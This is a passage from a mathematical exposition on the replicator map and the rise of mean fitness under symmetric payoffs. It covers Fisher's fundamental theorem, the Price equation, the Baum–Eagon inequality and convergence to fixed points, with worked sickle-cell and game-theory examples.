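Everything in it except the last factor stays the same when $j$ and $k$ trade places. The sum with $w_k$ in place of $w_j$ therefore has the same value, and so does the average of the two:

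$$\sum_{i,j,k} a_{ij}a_{ik}\,x_ix_jx_k\,\frac{w_j + w_k}{2} .$$

The average of two non-negative numbers is at least their geometric mean, so $(w_j + w_k)/2 \geq \sqrt{w_jw_k}$. This is where the proof needs non-negative payoffs, first for the square roots to exist and then for the coefficients $a_{ij}a_{ik}$ to preserve the direction of the inequality. After the replacement, the sums over $j$ and $k$ are identical and combine into a square:

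$$m^2\,m(x') \;\geq\; \sum_i x_i\Big(\sum_j a_{ij}x_j\sqrt{w_j}\Big)^2 .$$

The right-hand side is an average of squares, with the shares $x_i$ as weights. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, an average of squares is at least the square of the average, which gives

$$m^2\,m(x') \;\geq\; \Big(\sum_{i,j} x_i\,a_{ij}\,x_j\sqrt{w_j}\Big)^2 .$$

For each $j$, the terms that depend on $i$ add up to $\sum_i a_{ij}x_i$, a sum down column $j$ of the matrix. The payoff $w_j$ is a sum along row $j$. Symmetry makes the two equal, and no other line of the proof uses it. The inequality becomes

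$$m^2\,m(x') \;\geq\; \Big(\sum_j x_j\,w_j^{3/2}\Big)^2 .$$

The last step is Jensen's inequality, which states that the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average. The function $u^{3/2}$ is convex, and the average of the payoffs is $m$. So the bracket is at least $m^{3/2}$, its square is at least $m^3$, and division by $m^2$ gives $m(x') \geq m(x)$. ∎

The same last step implies that $m(x') = m(x)$ only if $x$ is a fixed point. Since $u^{3/2}$ is strictly convex, Jensen's inequality is strict unless all strategies with a positive share earn the same payoff, which is the equal-payoff condition for a fixed point.

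In the sickle-cell example at $(0.5,\ 0.5)$, the successive expressions are

$$0.506 \;\geq\; 0.501 \;\geq\; 0.484 \;\geq\; 0.465 .$$

The first quantity is $m^2\,m(x')$ and the last is $m^3$. Dividing both by $m^2 \approx 0.601$ gives the new mean, 0.843, and the old mean, 0.775. Most of the gap comes from the Cauchy–Schwarz and Jensen inequalities.

### A lower bound on the rise

The theorem does not give the size of the rise, so it does not by itself exclude a population that gains fitness in ever smaller amounts while remaining far from any fixed point. A more careful version of the last step excludes this case.

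Let $M$ be the largest entry of $A$. All payoffs lie between 0 and $M$. The second derivative of $u^{3/2}$ is $\tfrac34 u^{-1/2}$, which is at least $3/(4\sqrt M)$ on that range, so the curve lies above its tangent at $m$ by a definite amount:

$$u^{3/2} \;\geq\; m^{3/2} + \tfrac32\sqrt m\,(u - m) + \frac{3}{8\sqrt M}(u - m)^2 .$$

Put $u = w_j$ and average over the population. The middle term disappears because the average of $w_j - m$ is zero, and the last term turns into the payoff variance:

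$$\sum_j x_j\,w_j^{3/2} \;\geq\; m^{3/2} + \frac{3}{8\sqrt M}\,V(x) .$$

Squaring both sides, dropping the term with $V(x)^2$ and dividing by $m^2$ gives

$$m(x') - m(x) \;\geq\; \frac{3}{4\sqrt{Mm}}\,V(x) \;\geq\; \frac{3}{4M}\,V(x) ,$$

where the second inequality holds because $m \leq M$. Mehta and colleagues prove the bound for two populations, with the constant $3/(8M)$ in front of the sum of two variances. When the two populations are identical, the variances are equal and the constant doubles.

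Mean fitness can never exceed $M$, so from a starting state $x$ its increases over all generations add up to at most $M - m(x)$. The payoff variances therefore add up to at most $\tfrac43 M\,(M - m(x))$. Since the variances are non-negative and have a finite sum, they must tend to zero, so the strategies present come closer to earning the same payoff along every orbit.

The bound is a crude measure of time. In the sickle-cell example, $M = 1$ and the mean cannot rise beyond about 0.911, so the bound implies that a population starting at $(0.5,\ 0.5)$ spends at most 18 generations with a variance above 0.01, but it actually spends two. Mehta and colleagues also point out that the guaranteed rise can be arbitrarily small at some states, so the bound alone does not limit how long a population takes to converge. A population that starts very near a fixed point it will eventually leave has almost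 no payoff variance and may stay nearby for many generations.

### Steps that pass the peak

Seneta's note concerns a stronger bound, $m(x') - m(x) \geq V(x)/m$. For two strategies it always holds, and a short calculation shows why. If $w_1 - w_2 = g$, then $V = x_1x_2g^2$, and the step moves a share $x_1x_2g/m$ from one strategy to the other. Inserting this into the exact formula gives

$$m(x') - m(x) = \frac{V(x)}{m}\left(1 + \frac{a_{11}x_1 + a_{22}x_2}{m}\right) .$$

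No term in the bracket is negative, so the rise is at least $V/m$. It is exactly $V/m$ in the example where both kinds of double copy are lethal. For the sickle-cell matrix at $(0.5,\ 0.5)$, $V/m$ is 0.040 and the bracket is 1.71, so mean fitness rises by 0.068.

By the exact formula, mean fitness rises by at least $V/m$ if and only if $2V/m + 2Q \geq 0$. The left side is the slope of the quadratic in $t$ at the end of the step, so the bound means that the quadratic has not started to fall by then. With two strategies, the population therefore never passes the point of highest mean fitness on the line it travels along.

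With three strategies, mean fitness can fall along part of the straight line from one state to the next. Seneta cites an example by J. F. C. Kingman and E. Thompson in which $a_{11} = 1$, $a_{23} = a_{32} = h$ and all other payoffs are zero. Take $h = 10$ and the state $(0.5,\ 0.48,\ 0.02)$. Strategy 3 is rare but has fitness 4.8, while the mean is 0.442, so its share rises to 0.217 in one generation. The new state is about $(0.566,\ 0.217,\ 0.217)$, with mean fitness 1.263. Along the line between the two states, the mean reaches 1.274 about nine tenths of the way and then falls. The total rise of 0.821 is less than $V/m$, which is 0.927.

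The map can overshoot a peak, but never by enough to end up below its starting height. Mean fitness is also higher at every intermediate point than at the start. J. Rosner and W. Timischl obtained this result in 1979, and *On an inequality arising from population genetics* (1987) gives an elementary proof. The result also follows from the theorem. The quadratic starts with a positive slope and ends above its starting value, so it must stay above that value in between.

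For some matrices, mean fitness is guaranteed to rise steadily along the whole step. If $Q$ is never negative, the mean rises by at least $2V/m$, but then a fixed point with all strategies present is a minimum of mean fitness and hence unstable. Seneta adds the matrices whose off-diagonal entries are all equal, a class that also includes stable cases. In genetic terms, all individuals with two different alleles are equally fit, while those with two copies of the same allele may have any fitness.

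### Who proved it

Several people proved the theorem within about two years. H. P. Mulholland and C. A. B. Smith published *An inequality arising in genetical theory* in 1959, and P. A. G. Scheuer and S. P. H. Mandel published a proof in the journal *Heredity* that same year. F. V. Atkinson, G. A. Watterson and P. A. P. Moran published *A matrix inequality* in 1960. In 1961 Kingman gave a simple proof and showed that the result belongs to a large class of inequalities about averages over some of several indices.

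Later authors divide the credit differently. Hofbauer credits Mulholland and Smith, Atkinson and his co-authors, and Kingman, but not Scheuer and Mandel. A follow-up to Kingman's paper, *An inequality involving Radon-Nikodym derivatives* (1967), describes the 1960 inequality as a slight generalisation of Scheuer and Mandel's result.

Mandel (1968), in *Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, reports an observation by the geneticist A. W. F. Edwards that the general theorem was published before Moran proved the two-allele case in a 1962 book. According to Edwards, this happened because everyone had assumed that the two-allele case followed directly from Sewall Wright's work.

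### The Baum–Eagon inequality

A few years later the same inequality turned up in statistics, in a much more general form. The theorem of Baum and Eagon (1967), in *An Inequality with Applications to Statistical Estimation for Probabilistic Functions*, is about polynomials. Let $P$ be a polynomial in $x_1, \dots, x_n$ with non-negative coefficients, and let it be *homogeneous* of degree $d$, which means that every term is a product of $d$ variables, counting repeats. Define a map on the simplex by

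$$x_i' = \frac{x_i\,\partial P/\partial x_i}{\sum_k x_k\,\partial P/\partial x_k} .$$

Then $P(x') > P(x)$ unless $x' = x$.

Mean fitness is such a polynomial, with $d = 2$. For symmetric payoffs, $\partial m/\partial x_i = 2w_i$, so the numerator is $2x_iw_i$, the denominator is $2m$, and their ratio is the replicator map. The theorem about mean fitness is therefore a special case. Polynomials of higher degree cover encounters among three or more individuals, provided that all participants earn the same payoff.

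Baum and Eagon's proof takes a different route from the one above, and for mean fitness it is even shorter. Let $t_{ij} = a_{ij}x_ix_j$, so that the $t_{ij}$ add up to $m$. In the next generation the corresponding term is $t_{ij}w_iw_j/m^2$. Each positive $t_{ij}$ is then a product of two factors,

$$t_{ij} = \left(\frac{t_{ij}\,w_iw_j}{m^2}\right)^{1/3}\left(\frac{t_{ij}\,m}{\sqrt{w_iw_j}}\right)^{2/3} .$$

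Hölder's inequality, a relative of Cauchy–Schwarz for unequal powers, allows the sum to move inside each bracket:

$$m \;\leq\; m(x')^{1/3}\left(\sum_{i,j}\frac{t_{ij}\,m}{\sqrt{w_iw_j}}\right)^{2/3} .$$

A geometric mean is at most the arithmetic mean, so $1/\sqrt{w_iw_j}$ is at most $\tfrac12(1/w_i + 1/w_j)$. For symmetric payoffs, the terms $t_{ij}$ with a fixed $i$ sum to $x_iw_i$, and those with a fixed $j$ sum to $x_jw_j$. The fitness factors therefore cancel, and the second bracket is at most $m\sum_i x_i = m$. This gives $m \leq m(x')^{1/3}m^{2/3}$. Cubing both sides and dividing by $m^2$ gives $m \leq m(x')$.

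For some polynomials, the strict inequality has to come from Hölder's inequality rather than from the comparison of geometric and arithmetic means, to which Baum and Eagon attribute it. If $P = x_1^2 + x_2^2$, for example, each term contains only one variable, so the comparison is always an equality.

The full theorem allows the variables to form several groups, each summing to 1, as its main application requires. Baum and Eagon wanted to estimate the transition probabilities of a Markov chain, a random process in which the next state depends only on the current one. The observer sees only a signal, which several states may share. The probabilities of moving from a given state to each possible next state sum to 1, so they form one group.

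The probability of the observed signals is a sum over all hidden paths that could have produced them. Each path contributes a product of transition probabilities, so this sum is a homogeneous polynomial with non-negative coefficients. The map replaces the current estimate of the transition probability from state $i$ to state $j$ with the expected number of such transitions divided by the expected number of departures from $i$, both given the observations. By the theorem, each round of re-estimation either makes the observations more probable or leaves the estimate unchanged.

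The second application was G. R. Blakley's ecological model, in which the polynomial is a population's growth rate, or "adaptation". Baum and Eagon conclude that adaptation never decreases under selection on one gene, which they call "clearly a desirable feature of the model".

Being able to choose the polynomial is useful when mean fitness can fall. Mehta and colleagues study two genes in which each allele mutates into every other allele of its gene with the same small probability. Mutation keeps reintroducing unfit alleles, so mean fitness may drop. Mehta and colleagues therefore apply the inequality to a power of mean fitness multiplied by powers of all the allele shares. This product rises every generation until the population reaches a fixed point, so whenever mean fitness falls, the product of the shares must rise.

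### What happens without symmetry

The prisoner's dilemma shows that the theorem fails for games in general. Each player either cooperates (strategy 1) or defects (strategy 2), with payoffs

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 4 & 2 \end{pmatrix} .$$

As Hofbauer and Sigmund describe it, defection is the dominating strategy, but two defectors earn less than two cooperators. Here a defector always earns 1 more than a cooperator in the same population, because $4 - 3 = 2 - 1 = 1$. The mean fitness is $m(x) = 2 + x_1$, so it rises and falls with the share of cooperators.

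At $x_1 = 0.9$, cooperators earn 2.8, defectors earn 3.8 and the mean is 2.9. In the next generation the share of cooperators is $0.9 \cdot 2.8/2.9 \approx 0.869$, and the mean falls to 2.869. The mean keeps falling towards 2, because a cooperator never earns more than 3 and so the ratio of defectors to cooperators grows by at least a third in every generation.

All entries of this matrix are positive, so the proof must fail at the line that uses symmetry. The first part gives $m^2\,m(x') \approx 24.13$ and, after Cauchy–Schwarz, a valid lower bound of 23.84. The next line would replace the column sums with the payoffs $w_j$ and raise the bound to 24.58, which exceeds 24.13. The column sum for strategy $j$ is the average payoff that others receive from meeting a user of $j$. A cooperator gives others 3.1 on average and earns 2.8, while a defector gives 1.1 and earns 3.8.

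For an arbitrary matrix, write $c_i = \sum_j a_{ji}x_j$ for what strategy $i$ gives to others. The exact formula for the change in mean fitness becomes

$$m(x') - m(x) = \frac{V(x) + \operatorname{Cov}(w, c)}{m} + Q ,$$

where the covariance, taken over the population, is positive if the strategies that earn more also tend to give more. Under symmetry $c_i = w_i$, the covariance equals $V(x)$, and the earlier formula returns. In the prisoner's dilemma the defectors earn 1 more and give 2 less, so the covariance is $-2V(x)$. Since $Q$ happens to be zero for this matrix, the mean falls by exactly $V(x)/m$ in every generation.

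Suppose now that the two players pool their payoffs and split them equally. A cooperator and a defector who meet then earn 2.5 each, which gives the symmetric matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 2.5 \\ 2.5 & 2 \end{pmatrix} .$$

Mean fitness is still $2 + x_1$ at every state, because pooling does not change the total. But cooperators now earn 0.5 more than defectors, and from $x_1 = 0.9$ their share rises to about 0.916 in one step. The map for this game is also the one that Baum and Eagon's method produces from the polynomial $2 + x_1$, written in the homogeneous form $3x_1^2 + 5x_1x_2 + 2x_2^2$. Mean fitness therefore rises with pooling and falls without it, even though it is the same function of $x_1$ in both games.

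## How the result relates to Fisher's fundamental theorem

In *The Genetical Theory of Natural Selection* (1930), R. A. Fisher stated that the fitness of any organism increases at a rate "equal to its genetic variance in fitness at that time". He called this the fundamental theorem of natural selection, compared it with the second law of thermodynamics and gave it "the supreme position among the biological sciences". In *Fisher's 'fundamental theorem' made clear* (1972), Price reports that later geneticists called the derivation "recondite", "very difficult" and "entirely obscure".

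Fisher's sentence gives the size of the increase in mean fitness, while the theorem about the replicator map gives only its sign. Fisher also did not restrict his claim to one gene, random mating or constant chances of survival. The narrower result has the same name because its continuous-time version, $dm/dt = 2V$, looks like Fisher's sentence in symbols. The next few paragraphs show that $2V$ is a genetic variance. Since a variance cannot be negative, mean fitness cannot fall, which is what game theorists and computer scientists mostly need for their convergence proofs.

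Bratus, Novozhilov and Semenov (2017), in *Adaptive Fitness Landscape for Replicator Systems*, describe how Fisher's theorem became associated with Sewall Wright's image of an adaptive landscape, in which populations climb the surface of mean fitness. Bratus, Drozhzhin and Yakushkina (2026), in *Mathematical Models of Evolution and Replicator Systems Dynamics*, take the theorem to mean only that mean fitness does not decrease. They regard it as a postulate added to Darwin's principles, because Fisher did not prove it for a specific model.

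### Additive genetic variance

For symmetric payoffs, the exact formula for the change over one generation, with $Q = \sum_{i,j} a_{ij}d_id_j$ for the step $d = x' - x$, was

$$m(x') - m(x) = \frac{2V(x)}{m} + Q .$$

To see what $2V$ means in genetics, consider an individual with alleles $i$ and $j$, whose fitness is $a_{ij}$. We look for the best approximation to these fitnesses in which each allele makes its own separate contribution:

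$$a_{ij} \approx m + \alpha_i + \alpha_j .$$

"Best" means that the squared errors, weighted by the genotype frequencies $x_ix_j$, have the smallest possible sum. Setting the derivative with respect to $\alpha_i$ to zero gives $\alpha_i = w_i - m$, the amount by which the average fitness $w_i$ of allele $i$ exceeds the population mean. Geneticists call $\alpha_i$ the *average effect* of the allele. The variance of the approximate fitnesses is

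$$\sum_{i,j} x_ix_j(\alpha_i + \alpha_j)^2 = 2\sum_i x_i\alpha_i^2 = 2V(x),$$

because the average effects have mean zero and the cross terms cancel. This is the *additive genetic variance*, which is what Fisher meant by "genetic variance".

In the sickle-cell example at $(0.5,\ 0.5)$, the average effects are $0.175$ for the ordinary allele and $-0.175$ for the sickle allele.

| Genotype | Share now | Share in next generation | Fitness | Additive approximation |
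|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two ordinary copies | 0.2500 | 0.3757 | 0.9 | 1.125 |
| One copy of each | 0.5000 | 0.4745 | 1 | 0.775 |
| Two sickle copies | 0.2500 | 0.1498 | 0.2 | 0.425 |

Here $V = 0.0306$ and $2V/m = 0.0790$. The share of the ordinary allele rises by 0.1129, so $Q = 0.1129^2 \times (0.9 - 2 + 0.2) = -0.0115$. To five decimal places, the sum is $0.07903 - 0.01147 = 0.06756$, which is the true change in mean fitness. The remainder $Q$ is negative because individuals with one copy of each allele have higher fitness than the additive approximation gives them, and their share falls.

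The additive genetic variance alone therefore overstates the rise in mean fitness here. It cannot be negative, but that does not prove the theorem for the discrete map.

The remainder is zero if every heterozygote's fitness is halfway between those of the two corresponding homozygotes. Grafen (2018) works through such a case, from Ewens and Lessard, in *The left hand side of the Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*. The three genotypes have fitnesses 1.1, 1.0 and 0.9 and start with shares 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. The additive variance is 0.0056 and the mean fitness is 0.98, so the mean rises by $0.0056/0.98 = 0.0057$ in the first generation.

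### Constant fitnesses without mating

The relation between variance and growth is simplest for organisms that copy themselves. Suppose that each individual of type $i$ leaves $f_i$ offspring of the same type, whatever the rest of the population looks like. With $\bar f$ for the mean, the new share is $x_i' = x_if_i/\bar f$ and the new mean fitness is $\sum_i x_if_i^2/\bar f$. The average of the squares equals the variance plus the square of the average, so

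$$\bar f' - \bar f = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(f)}{\bar f} .$$

When each type's fitness is constant, mean fitness rises each generation by exactly the variance in fitness divided by the mean. If two types with fitnesses 1 and 2 are equally common, the mean is 1.5 and the variance is 0.25. After one generation the mean is $1.5 + 0.25/1.5 \approx 1.667$, and after two it is 1.8.

Ahmed, Goodgold and Kothari (2025), in *Cumulants, Moments and Selection*, extend the formula to any number of generations. The mean fitness after $t$ generations is the average of $f^{t+1}$ divided by the average of $f^t$, both taken over the original population. For $t = 2$ this gives $4.5/2.5 = 1.8$. They conclude that the division by the mean makes Fisher's theorem incorrect for fitness in the ordinary sense of offspring per generation. The theorem is correct for the instantaneous growth rate $r$, where $f = e^r$,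 and Fisher did define fitness as a growth rate. Grafen treats the version with the division as the normal form of the theorem in discrete time and credits Warren Ewens with writing it down in 1989.

Constant fitnesses correspond to a payoff matrix in which every entry of row $i$ is $f_i$. This matrix is not symmetric unless all the fitnesses are equal, so symmetry is sufficient for a rising mean but not necessary. With constant fitnesses, the mean rises by $V/m$, but the leading term for symmetric payoffs is $2V/m$. The two differ because a type with constant fitness does not affect the fitness of the others, whereas under symmetric payoffs an allele that improves survival also improves the survival of the allele that shares its body.

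By the same formula, if the three sickle-cell genotypes could clone themselves, their total variance of 0.112 would raise mean fitness by $0.112/0.775 \approx 0.144$, to 0.919. This is also the average fitness of the genotypes that survive to adulthood. Random mating then breaks up the surviving pairs of alleles and lowers the mean to 0.843 in the next generation of eggs, which reverses more than half of the gain from survival.

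### The Price equation

George Price found an equation that covers all these cases. Let $z_i$ be any numerical trait of type $i$, such as body size, let $\bar z$ be its population average, and let $\Delta z_i$ be the difference between the offspring's value and the parents'. The new average is $\sum_i x_i'(z_i + \Delta z_i)$. Subtracting the old average and substituting $x_i' = x_iw_i/m$ gives

$$\bar z' - \bar z = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w, z)}{m} + \sum_i x_i'\,\Delta z_i .$$

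The first term is positive when fitter types have larger values of the trait. The second term includes everything that changes the trait between parents and offspring. If the trait is fitness and each type's fitness is constant, the covariance is the variance in fitness, the second term is zero, and the equation reduces to the formula for clones.

For the replicator map, payoffs depend on the state, so the second term remains even if offspring copy their parents perfectly:

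$$m(x') - m(x) = \frac{V(x)}{m} + \sum_i x_i'\big(w_i(x') - w_i(x)\big) .$$

In the sickle-cell example the two terms are 0.0395 and 0.0280. The total is again 0.0676, but the earlier formula divided it into 0.0790 and $-0.0115$. Both formulas are correct identities, and the algebra does not determine which term should be called the effect of selection. Grafen explains how to get the earlier division from Price's equation by applying it to individuals and taking $z$ to be the *breeding value*, the sum of the average effects of an individual's alleles. The covariance term is then the additive genetic variance divided by mean fitness.

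### Price's reading of Fisher

Price argued in 1972 that geneticists had tried to prove the wrong statement. They took "rate of increase in fitness" to mean the total change in mean fitness, but Fisher meant only the part caused by natural selection. Price writes mean fitness as a sum of gene frequencies $Q_k$ multiplied by regression coefficients $b_k$, which play the role of average effects. (These $Q_k$ have no connection with the remainder $Q$.) The total change then divides exactly into two parts:

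$$\Delta\Big(\sum_k b_kQ_k\Big) = \sum_k b_k\,(Q_k' - Q_k) + \sum_k (b_k' - b_k)\,Q_k' .$$

The first part comes from the change in gene frequencies, with the average effects held at their old values. According to Price, Fisher's theorem is that this part equals the additive genetic variance. For discrete generations, it equals that variance divided by mean fitness.

In the table for the sickle-cell example, applying the old additive approximation to the new genotype shares gives an average of 0.854. This exceeds the old mean of 0.775 by 0.079, which is $2V/m$. All other effects on mean fitness belong to the second part, which Fisher classed as a change of environment. These include weather and competing species, but also *dominance*, which makes the mixed individual's fitness differ from the midpoint, and *epistasis*, the interaction between different genes. Fisher justified this classification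 by treating a change in gene frequencies as a change in each gene's environment.

Price supports this reading with Fisher's text. Just before stating the theorem, Fisher attributes the increase to "all changes in gene ratio". Fisher also held that the average growth rate of a species must stay near zero, since the species would otherwise die out or overrun the earth. A theorem about steady growth in total mean fitness would contradict this view. Frank (2026), in *Causal attribution by the chain rule*, adds that in 1941 Fisher denied ever having written about the evolution of mean fitness and wondered why Wright kept linking the theorem to it.

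Ewens's 1989 paper drew wide attention to Price's interpretation, and A. W. F. Edwards, who had suspected as early as 1967 that Fisher was right, also adopted it. Plutynski (2006), in *What was Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection*, also defends the view that the theorem is true if one uses its terms strictly as Fisher defined them. On this reading, the theorem covers any number of genes, with arbitrary dominance, epistasis and linkage, and any system of mating. Grafen notes that the alleles must still follow Mendel's rules and share the same pattern of inheritance, which excludes sex-linked genes, for example.

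Fisher's theorem is general, but the standard by which it measures improvement in fitness can change from one generation to the next. In the sickle-cell example, the difference between the average effects of the two alleles falls from 0.35 to 0.248 in one generation. Price concludes that this constant improvement "does not necessarily get anywhere" by any fixed standard, and that mean fitness is about as likely to fall as to rise.

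Price ends his paper by calling for a theorem about fitness measured by a fixed standard. The inequality of 1959 was already such a theorem for one gene under random mating, with constant survival probabilities. It concerns the total change in mean fitness and uses the same $a_{ij}$ in every generation. Neither the inequality nor Fisher's theorem implies the other, and a convergence proof for the replicator map needs the inequality.

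### When total mean fitness falls

The inequality covers a single gene. With two genes, recombination can reduce mean fitness because it reshuffles the combinations of alleles that parents pass on. Suppose a haploid organism has one gene with alleles $A$ and $a$ and another with alleles $B$ and $b$. The combinations $AB$ and $ab$ have fitness 1, while $Ab$ and $aB$ have fitness 0.5. The population starts with equal numbers of $AB$ and $ab$, so every individual has fitness 1 and there is no variance in fitness for selection to act on.

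Half of all random matings now bring $AB$ and $ab$ together. If the genes are closely linked and recombine in 10 per cent of the offspring of such matings, 5 per cent of the next generation carry an unfit combination. Mean fitness drops from 1 to 0.975. All four variants are still as common as before, so the part of the change that Fisher's theorem describes is zero, and the loss comes entirely from new combinations of the same genes.

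*Mutation* can lower the mean even in organisms that copy themselves. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, first reviews the standard biological model, in which the Price equation for fitness becomes

$$\bar f' - \bar f = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(f)}{\bar f} + \sum_i x_i'\,(\text{mean fitness of } i\text{'s offspring types} - f_i) ,$$

where $x_i'$ is the share of type $i$ after selection but before mutation. *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference* (2026) obtains an equivalent decomposition and identifies the first term with Fisher's selection component. Most mutations that affect fitness are harmful, so the second term is usually negative.

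Ahmed and colleagues simulated this balance with mutation rates based on influenza. They began with a million individuals of fitness 1 and gave each a 20 per cent chance of a harmful mutation per generation. Mean fitness fell and then fluctuated around 0.8, while the variance in fitness among individuals was 0.035. Selection was still adding about $0.035/0.8 \approx 0.044$ to the mean each generation, and mutation was removing the same amount. Their theory predicts that mean fitness will settle around the fitness of the best type multiplied by the probability of escaping mutation, which here is $1 \times 0.8 = 0.8$.

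*Fisher, Fitness, and the Fundamentals of Population Genetics* (The Panda's Thumb, 2024) describes a paper whose main claim was that Fisher's theorem, once "corrected", predicts declining fitness. Creationist outlets presented this as a refutation of Darwinian evolution. Biologists including Joe Felsenstein and Mike Lynch replied that the theorem was never the foundation of evolutionary theory, because most of the mathematics of selection predated it. The simulation suggests another answer, that mean fitness need not fall indefinitely under harmful mutation. Ahmed and colleagues find that a balance is possible as long as some offspring escape such mutations, and that fitness can keep rising when they include beneficial mutations as well.

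The third cause is *frequency dependence* without symmetric payoffs, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Another example is a hawk–dove game in which hawks earn 1 against hawks and 4 against doves, while doves earn 2 against hawks and 3 against doves. When hawks make up 20 per cent of the population, they earn 3.4 on average, doves earn 2.8 and the mean is 2.92. The share of hawks then rises to 23.3 per cent. The selection term $V/m$ adds $0.020$ to mean fitness, but both strategies now meet more hawks and earn less, which subtracts $0.048$. Mean fitness therefore falls by 0.028.

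In *The invariance and non-decreasing expectation of an evolutionary path characteristic*, Yu, Hui and colleagues (2025) derive the same division for any two-strategy game in continuous time. The rate of change of mean fitness is the payoff variance plus the average rate at which the strategies' fitnesses change.

The loss can be permanent. In their 2026 book, Bratus and his co-authors consider a *hypercycle* of three types, each of which needs the previous one in order to reproduce. With reproduction coefficients 0.25, 0.3 and 0.35, the stable equilibrium of the continuous-time equation is at about $(0.327,\ 0.280,\ 0.393)$, where mean fitness is 0.098. Mean fitness has its maximum, 0.101, at $(0.269,\ 0.385,\ 0.346)$. A population that starts at the maximum therefore ends up with lower mean fitness.

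### Objections to the partial change

If mean fitness can fall while the theorem remains true, the theorem's usefulness is open to question. Price was disappointed that Fisher had classed interactions between genes as environment and that the standard of fitness shifted from one moment to the next. Grafen, in *A simple completion of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection*, reports that Ewens and Edwards also doubt the theorem's usefulness. They see the point of a formula for total mean fitness but not of one for Fisher's partial change.

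In the 2018 paper, Grafen replies that separating selection from the rest of evolution was Fisher's whole purpose. Fisher's book opens with the sentence "Natural Selection is not Evolution." Selection acts without foresight, so a measure of it should not include changes in fitness that arise only after it has acted. This answers the complaint about the shifting standard. In the hawk–dove example, hawks spread because they earn more at the time, even though everyone's payoff later falls.

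To address the complaint about interactions between genes, Grafen proposes testing whether a measure of selection is zero when all genotypes have the same fitness. For example, plants might be 100 cm tall if they carry two copies of the same allele and 80 cm if they carry two different alleles. Under random mating with equally common alleles, the average height is 90 cm. If the plants switch to self-fertilisation, the proportion of plants with two different alleles halves in one generation and the average height rises to 95 cm. Selection cannot be the cause, because allele frequencies stay the same and all plants have the same number of offspring. The additive part of the change is zero, as the test requires, and the non-additive part is the full 5 cm.

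The test shows that non-additive change can occur without selection, but not that selection never causes any. In the replicator map, mating is always random and only selection changes allele frequencies. $Q$ is zero unless those frequencies change, so the $-0.0115$ in the sickle-cell example is also a consequence of selection, even though Fisher's definition excludes it.

Frank similarly argues that the formula for Fisher's division is the ordinary product rule for differences, and that it has a causal meaning only once someone decides what to hold fixed. Economists use the same algebra to study wage gaps. They divide the gap between two groups into a part due to differences in, say, education and a part due to differences in how much education pays. They often care most about the second part, which corresponds to the part Fisher set aside. They have also long debated which group's pay rates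 to use as the reference.

For genes, too, the average effects can be held fixed at either their old or their new values. In the sickle-cell example, the selection part is 0.0790 with the old effects and 0.0561 with the new ones. The true change, 0.0676, is halfway between them, as it always is when mean fitness is quadratic. Fisher's choice of the old effects fits the idea that selection depends only on present conditions, but either choice is algebraically valid.

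Recent authors still disagree about the theorem, largely because they use the name for different statements. Yu and colleagues write that it does not apply to games with frequency-dependent fitness, and Harris writes that it no longer holds when mutation is appreciable. *Limits on the evolutionary rates of biological traits* (2024) calls its validity "rather limited" for similar reasons. These criticisms are correct for the total change but do not affect Fisher's statement as Price read it. Frank defends the partial change as a legitimate way to isolate one force, much as a physicist separates gravity from the path of a falling body. He sees "no resolution" between those who find this separation useful and those who find it misleading, and he recommends understanding both views.

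Field biologists and geneticists have applied the partial reading. *Realization of ongoing evolutionary adaptation in the field* (2026) measures plant fitness as the number of seeds produced per seed planted and follows Price in dividing the change between generations into parts. In *Estimating the additive genetic variance for relative fitness*, Arun, Angus-Henry and colleagues (2025) estimate the variance that appears in Fisher's theorem from changes in allele frequency.

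## Proving that every population settles at a single point

For symmetric payoffs, mean fitness never falls and cannot exceed the largest payoff $M$, so along every orbit it converges to some limit $m^*$. Many different states can have the same mean fitness, so this does not yet prove that the population shares converge.

The state in generation $t$ is $x(t)$, and the mean fitness at the start is $m_0$. Until the last part of this section, we assume that $A$ is symmetric with non-negative entries and that $m_0$ is positive. These assumptions keep the map defined along the whole orbit.

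### The limit set

The *limit set* of an orbit is the set of all states to which the orbit comes arbitrarily close infinitely often. It is never empty, because an infinite sequence in a closed and bounded region always has an accumulation point. The theorem about mean fitness determines the form of the limit set.

Every state $p$ in the limit set has mean fitness $m^*$, since $m$ is continuous. Every such state is also a fixed point. Whenever the orbit comes close to $p$, it is close to the image of $p$ one generation later, so the image is also in the limit set and has the same mean fitness $m^*$. A step leaves mean fitness unchanged only at a fixed point, so $p$ is fixed. Seneta (1978), in *A relaxation view of a genetic problem*, treats this as a case of a general fact about continuous maps that never lower some continuous function.

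The limit set is also *connected*, meaning that it does not split into separate pieces. Each share changes by $x_i(w_i - m)/m$, where $w_i = (Ax)_i$, so the length of a step is at most $\sqrt{V(x)}/m_0$. The payoff variances have a finite sum, so the step lengths tend to zero. Suppose the limit set split into two pieces a distance $\delta$ apart. The orbit would cross between them infinitely often, and once its steps were shorter than $\delta/3$, every crossing would include a state at least $\delta/3$ from both pieces. These states would accumulate at a point that is also at least $\delta/3$ from both pieces but belongs to the limit set, which is a contradiction.

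So the limit set is a connected set of fixed points that all have the same mean fitness. If the map has only finitely many fixed points, a connected set of them can only be a single point, and the orbit converges to it. A generic symmetric matrix has at most $2^n - 1$ fixed points, so this argument proves convergence for almost all symmetric payoffs, including the sickle-cell matrix and the matrix with six fixed points.

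### Orbits that might drift for ever

The exceptional matrices have a continuum of fixed points, which can arise from just two gene variants with the same effect on survival. For these matrices, the argument proves only *set convergence*, meaning that the distance from the population to the set of fixed points goes to zero. *Pointwise convergence* is stronger and means that each orbit approaches a single state. In *Average Case Performance of Replicator Dynamics in Potential Games*, Panageas and Piliouras (2014) point out that a system with only set convergence may never come to rest. In *Natural Selection as an Inhibitor of Genetic Diversity*, Mehta and colleagues describe a possible failure in which an orbit might enter and leave the neighbourhood of a fixed point infinitely often.

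An orbit can drift for ever even if its steps shrink to zero. For example, a point on a line whose position at time $t$ is $\sin(\ln t)$ takes steps shorter than $1/t$, but it keeps travelling back and forth between $-1$ and $1$. Each crossing ends at about 23 times the value of $t$ at which it began. The squares of its steps have a finite sum, and the bound on the payoff variances proves only this much for the replicator map. To rule out endless drift, one has to show that the steps themselves have a finite sum, or find another way to trap the orbit.

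In simple cases a conserved quantity does the trapping. Take

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 2 \\ 1 & 1 & 2 \\ 2 & 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

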